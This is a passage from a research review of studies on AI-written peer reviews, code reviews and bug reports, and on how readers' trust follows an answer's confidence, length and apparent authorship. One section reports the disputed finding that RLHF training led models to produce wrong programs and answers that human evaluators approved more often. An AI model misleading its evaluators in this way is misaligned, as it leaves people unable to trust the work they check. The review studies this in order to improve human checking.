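One passage can refute a reviewer's claim that something is missing from a paper, but confirming the claim requires searching the whole paper and its appendices. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review comment that criticised a paper for testing its method only on Gopher, a non-public language model. The criticised paper has a section that points to results with OPT-6B, a public model.

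Song and colleagues try to automate this kind of check. A language model splits each comment into separate statements about the paper, and a cheaper model compares each statement with the text. The comment counts as false if any of its statements is judged false. Given a random pair of comments on language-technology papers, one false and one correct, this method ranked the false one as more suspicious about 63% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.5 did when it read the whole paper. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a person still has to make the final decision.

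### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI, a major AI conference, used AI reviews in the autumn of 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in its main track received one. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, explain how their system produced them:

1. It converted the PDF to text, because GPT-5 had misread some equations and tables in the PDF alone. The model received both versions.
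2. GPT-5 examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, one after another. It could run Python code to check calculations and search the web for related work.
3. It wrote a review, compared it with the paper to find unsupported claims, and revised it.

The batch took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, and OpenAI paid for it. Another model then checked the reviews for problems such as offensive language or disclosed identities, and people inspected the ones it flagged. That model was not given the papers, so it could not check whether a criticism was true.

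The AI reviews were clearly labelled and contained no score or recommendation. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review they saw, and the organisers received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews.

Respondents rated their agreement with statements about each review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points, was for accurately identifying technical errors. AI reviews also scored higher for raising new points (0.61) and for thoroughness (0.48). But they did worse than human reviews on overemphasising minor issues (0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22), and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

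OpenAI's CriticGPT showed the same combination: it caught more real bugs than people did, but also invented more.

The overall differences are hard to interpret because the mix of raters differed between the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge all reviews more harshly than committee members do, this imbalance will make the AI reviews look better. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group and found larger differences among authors than among committee members. The survey was voluntary, and its responses cover at most 9% of the AI reviews.

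Of the committee members who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the review had changed their view of the paper.

The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. Commenters also complained that the reviews focused on trivial points, were too long, misread the paper, or showed little understanding of its field.

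### Helpful feedback and true feedback

*Assessing the Quality of Human- and AI-Generated Peer Reviews at AAAI 2026* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) describes the survey as a comparison of the usefulness and factual accuracy of human and AI reviews. However, the published results on accuracy are respondents' opinions. An author who has just received a harsh review isn't a neutral judge of whether its criticisms are true, and a committee member may not have checked them.

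Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 AI reviews and found that all the cited works existed, although one citation named the wrong venue. They also planted 783 errors in copies of earlier AAAI papers, and the system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. Two people who inspected 35 of the planted errors agreed that only 22 were serious enough for a reviewer to mention. Neither test measured what share of the criticisms sent to authors was true.

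Google's Paper Assistant Tool shows the difference between helpfulness and truth more clearly, because its users rated both. Authors could use it to check papers before submitting them to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, or ICML, a machine-learning conference. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92.7% of the 124 STOC respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% found it mostly or entirely factual. At ICML the figures were 90.7% and 64.8%. ICML itself reports that 73.3% found the feedback helpful, and neither account explains the discrepancy.

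An author can reasonably call feedback helpful even if much of it is false. One author said that the tool found an "embarrassingly simple bug" that had gone unnoticed for months and took seven or eight pages of new material to fix. Authors know their own papers, so they can usually dismiss a false objection quickly, but a committee member who received the same feedback would need much longer.

Google's researchers also tested the tool on 29 real errors in published mathematics and computer science papers. It found 89.7% of them, but the researchers do not say how many false errors it reported in the same papers.

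### Criticisms checked one by one

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could read the supplementary files and code and were limited to five criticisms per paper. A criticism counted as correct if its main point was true and clearly stated. The scientists then judged whether the correct criticisms were significant and whether the evidence for them was sufficient.

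| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made false or unclear criticisms more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The scientists who judged the criticisms also chose the best and worst human reviewers, which probably exaggerates the gap between those two rows.

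About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review. Of these, 81.8% were correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that a human had also made, a difference that could be due to chance. An editor therefore shouldn't dismiss an AI's objection just because no human reviewer raised it.

One common fault was reporting something as missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models. The expert answered that lines 489 to 496 and an equation described that correction. The most common fault was ignorance of a field's customs. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The detail was absent, but the expert explained that CERN, the laboratory where the work was done, keeps such information internal and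 doesn't expect authors to publish it. curl's maintainers rejected some scanner findings for similar reasons.

Many of the rejected criticisms were therefore errors of judgement. Song and colleagues reused the scientists' verdicts and classed only 2.5% of the human and AI comments as factual errors about the paper. This figure may be too low, because they identified factual errors from the scientists' written reasons, and only 178 of the rejected comments had a written reason.

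The scientists also disagreed with one another. Two of them independently judged 908 of the criticisms and gave the same verdict on correctness 85.8% of the time. Because most criticisms were correct, they would often have agreed by chance. The published counts imply that they both accepted 743, disagreed on about 129 and both rejected about 36. When one expert rejected a criticism, the other usually accepted it, so a single expert's verdict is weak evidence that a criticism is wrong. Experts should agree more easily on the objective errors in Bianchi and colleagues' study.

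Using language models as judges would save hundreds of hours, but Kim and colleagues' attempt suggests that they rate criticisms too favorably. In an automated version of the test on 78 papers, the judge rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, while the scientists gave that rating to 60.0%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro the figures were close, at 53.4% and 50.2%, so an editor could not correct the judge's ratings by subtracting a fixed amount.

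## How readers' trust follows confidence, length and apparent authorship

Language models are often too lenient when they judge criticisms. People can be too, especially when they have only the wording to go on.

### Certainty and length in quiz answers

The clearest experiments on readers' trust used quiz questions, not bug reports. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions with a language model's answers. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right.

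The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model itself had assigned to its answer, which participants never saw. To measure calibration, they grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average confidence in group m − share correct in group m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total. Suppose readers give 70 answers an average 90% chance of being right, and 60% of those are right. They give another 30 answers an average 50% chance, and 40% of those are right. The error is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24 percentage points.

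In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the participants' error was about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject. The models' probabilities were much better calibrated. Participants mostly erred by overestimating the answers' accuracy, but the choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, so anyone used to better answers would have overestimated their accuracy.

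Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, participants' confidence was higher for the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

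The researchers showed 179 of the participants explanations that began by saying the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The explanations were long, short or only that opening statement. Different participants saw different versions for the same question, so the differences in trust came from the text. More certain wording and longer explanations both raised participants' confidence. But participants who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who read only the statement of certainty (54% against 57% on the same measure).

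Steyvers and colleagues cite a similar result from peer review, where readers found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even though the content was the same.

### Fluent answers to programming questions

Most of the quiz participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers. An early study suggests that even programmers, who should be harder to mislead about programming, miss errors in fluent text. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The programmers overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. They preferred its answers 35% of the time, and when they preferred a wrong one, they said it was because the answer was comprehensive and well expressed.

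This is weak evidence about style because the group was tiny and no participant saw the same wrong answer in plainer language. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and the researchers themselves found incorrect information in 52% of the 517 answers they examined. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, though their mistakes may be harder to spot.

Later research on the effects of explanations is mixed. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants accepted or rejected code changes after seeing AI advice with three levels of explanation. Participants reported more trust when they were given more explanation, but those who reported more trust weren't more likely to follow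 the advice. A sample of 34 could easily miss a moderate effect, but the result still casts doubt on using reported trust as a substitute for observing what people decide.

### Wrong programs that passed the readers' tests

Readers who can run code can check it more reliably that way than by judging its style. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could make this check fail. In RLHF, developers train a model to produce output that people approve of, usually by having a second model predict people's ratings.

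Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it and write tests. Another 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text. None knew whether the model had produced the output before or after the training.

Training made the models' output barely more correct, but evaluators approved it more often. On programming problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after. Their acceptance of wrong answers about the texts rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another.

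The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original model's, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of a student's three to five tests, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the students depended more on testing.

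How far this applies to ordinary training is in dispute. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, rather than training it on human ratings. They did this because students in a pilot had written only about two simple tests per program. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic. After correcting these for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a post about the critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they don't dispute the general idea that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

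The critique weakens the claim that normal training makes models misleading, but it doesn't change what happened when students tested these particular programs. A few simple tests falsely reassured them, which is why the result matters for bug reports.

### Where an AI review directs attention

An AI review can also affect which parts of the code a person examines. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. The developers had 11 years of programming experience on average. They worked under three conditions:

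- without an AI review;
- with a review by GPT-4;
- with a review that named every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatic.

Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had raised. Most of those issues may have been real, so this trust wasn't necessarily misplaced. A more worrying result is that developers who received a review mostly commented on the places it mentioned, while those who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of the code. With GPT-4's help, developers found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase.

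Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind of review made them more confident in their own work.

A bug report that cites an exact line could have the same effect on a triager. This would help if that line is the cause. But if the report describes a real failure and cites the wrong line, a triager who checks only that line may wrongly conclude that the bug doesn't exist.

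### Pull requests marked as slop

Readers also reject submissions because of how they look. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in the title or a label. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. These were rare until the autumn of 2025, but contributors opened 342 of them in May 2026.

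Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests and closed 98% without merging, half of those within about six and a half hours. In a study from before AI coding tools, projects merged 85% of pull requests. The comparison is partly circular, because a maintainer who writes "slop" in a title has usually already decided against the change. However, the flagged pull requests weren't unusually large, since the median pull request changed two files in both studies.

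The researchers then searched the public comments on 1,779 of the pull requests for the reasons. The table lists the most common reasons, and a pull request can have more than one.

| Reason for flagging or closing | Maintainers | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| No reason stated | 439 | – |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | – |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | – |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 54 |
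| Pointless change | 92 | – |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
| Contributor's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicate of an open pull request | 76 | – |
| Too little sign of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | – |

Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests received no stated reason, but they count only 439 such cases, about a quarter of the total. Some 77% of those came from two projects, Click and Hugging Face's Transformers. In the other projects, maintainers gave no reason for about one in ten pull requests.

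In another 117 cases, the maintainer's only reason was that the pull request looked AI-generated. These two groups make up 31% of the pull requests. The maintainers may have been right about most of them. A maintainer who has read hundreds of bad changes may recognise another quickly and see no point in explaining why, or may discuss it in private. Only 4.1% of contributors protested, but this is weak evidence that the rest agreed, since many people who send such changes never come back.

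Nobody rechecked the rejected changes, so it is unknown how many were good. Besides merging 11 changes, maintainers reused all or part of 12 rejected ones in new pull requests. That is about 1% of the total and probably underestimates how many were good, because maintainers can't reuse a good change they closed without reading.

### Does the AI label cause the distrust?

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for them. When doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

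These are questionnaire answers, and people may behave differently during an actual review. Rahman and colleagues describe three experiments that varied what participants knew about the author. In the largest, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a code change labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex.

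The other two experiments were small and involved only students. In one, 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-made slightly less often, but the supposed author was an automated repair tool from before modern language models. In the other, 28 students repaired AI-generated code, and those who knew its origin did some kinds of checking more and performed better by some measures. So people may look more carefully at work labelled as machine-made without rejecting more of it. However, maintainers often closed the flagged pull requests within hours, which left little time for extra care.

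### What distrust costs true reports

Rejecting reports because they look AI-made makes sense if very few of them are true. Suppose checking a report takes an hour, and each real bug that a maintainer overlooks adds ten hours of work later. If 5% of these reports are real, closing one unread adds half an hour of work on average, which is less than the hour needed to check it. If 15% are real, closing one unread adds an hour and a half, so checking takes less time.

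A habit that saved time in 2025 could therefore do harm a year later. By April 2026, curl's confirmed rate was back at 15% to 16%, and almost every report showed signs of AI, so those signs had become as uninformative as polish was in the earlier example with Bayes' rule.

A project often loses less by rejecting a pull request than by rejecting a bug report, which may be the only record of its bug. Two thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to an existing issue, so the project still had a record of the problem and lost only a proposed fix. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers reply less often to AI-discovered reports, though it is unclear whether the reports' appearance is the reason.

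Distrust can also affect the rest of a project's tracker. The TianoCore community develops firmware, the software that starts a computer. *TianoForge* (2026) describes concerns in that community that undisclosed AI-assisted reports had undermined maintainers' trust in the bug data. Disclosure would help maintainers judge such contributions, but only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests disclosed AI use from the start.

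### The missing triage experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked triagers to judge the same bug report with different levels of confidence or different evidence. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on false AI-written security reports in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*. The only user study they list for the idea that readers mistake fluency for credibility is by Kabir and colleagues, and it didn't involve bug reports. They also overstate its result, writing that readers "consistently prefer" AI-generated explanations, although the programmers in the study preferred them only 35% of the time.

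An experiment on triage could use 40 reports, 20 known to be valid and 20 known to be invalid. Each triager would see one version of each report, which would be confident or hedged, long or short, and with or without a working reproducer. The researchers could compare how often triagers accepted valid and invalid reports in each version, and how long they took to decide.

Until someone does this, the quiz results apply only partly to triagers. Quiz participants seldom knew better than the model. With GPT-3.5's help they answered 51% of the questions correctly, about as many as the model did alone. Triagers know their software and can run it, so wording should have less influence on their final verdicts. It could matter more when a triager first skims a report and decides from the text whether it deserves more time.

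Length and confidence may even reduce maintainers' trust. Quiz participants had little reason to be suspicious of a long, confident explanation, but many maintainers have wasted hours on false reports written in that style. It seems safer to assume that triagers, like the quiz participants, find it hard to tell true from false by reading alone than to assume that they will believe whichever report is longest.

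Tufano and colleagues' experiment is closer to triage, because professional developers had the code in front of them. The largest program had only 528 lines, so they could have read all of it. In a project the size of curl, a triager has to rely much more on the report to know where to look, which may make the effect on attention stronger. Singh and colleagues' result could also apply to triage, since flaws are harder to find in a complicated argument about code. But their participants judged a single proposed change, while a triager also has to decide whether a failure happens and whether it matters.

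### Remedies and how well they work

Developers have few tested ways to deal with overreliance on AI. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers often worried that relying on AI would make reviews shallower. Respondents offered helpful strategies for the other severe problems with AI review, such as inaccurate comments, but not for this one.

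One possible remedy is to have the AI state its uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "not sure" for an answer with a low probability. For these responses, participants' estimates of whether the AI was right were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and nobody had used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. Participants' own answers also didn't improve, because they didn't know enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one.

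That last problem matters less in triage, because a triager doesn't have to supply a better answer and could use honest uncertainty to decide which report to check first. However, the models' probabilities ranked a right quiz answer above a wrong one only about three times in four, and they could rank bug reports better or worse. Whoever submits the report can also delete any doubts the AI expressed, and a reward for valid reports gives them a reason to.

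Another proposal is to separate what someone observed from what the AI inferred. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) recommends this for AI systems that assess young people's mental health from social media, which would tie each claim to identifiable evidence and leave a question open when the evidence is insufficient. Rahman and colleagues want review tools to distinguish AI-generated claims from evidence that a person has validated. Liu and colleagues recommend that someone who ran into a bug describe the original failure and then explain what the AI contributed.

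None of these proposals includes a test of whether it improves readers' verdicts. The nearest evidence comes from a fact-checking experiment described in *Show me the evidence* (2026). Participants cared most about the evidence behind an AI's output, whether or not they also received an explanation. They engaged with the sources much more when the evidence appeared next to the output than when they had to follow links. This suggests putting the command and the resulting stack trace at the top of a bug report, before the diagnosis. But reading more evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly if the AI has invented the trace.

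The third remedy is to rerun the failure before giving a verdict, though testing has limits. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, students who could run the programs still accepted almost half of the wrong ones from the trained model. Every student could run them, so the experiment didn't measure how many more they would have accepted by reading alone. A triager who reruns only the supplied reproducer is even less protected than those students in one respect, because the reporter chose the test. Changing the input would make the check more independent.

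*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* also cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to work on the task before seeing the advice. A triager could do something similar by running the reproducer and writing down what happened before reading the report's explanation. Chromium's triagers already skip the prose and look for the code first. In the experiment, though, the extra step took more effort, and a volunteer project may not be able to do it for every report.
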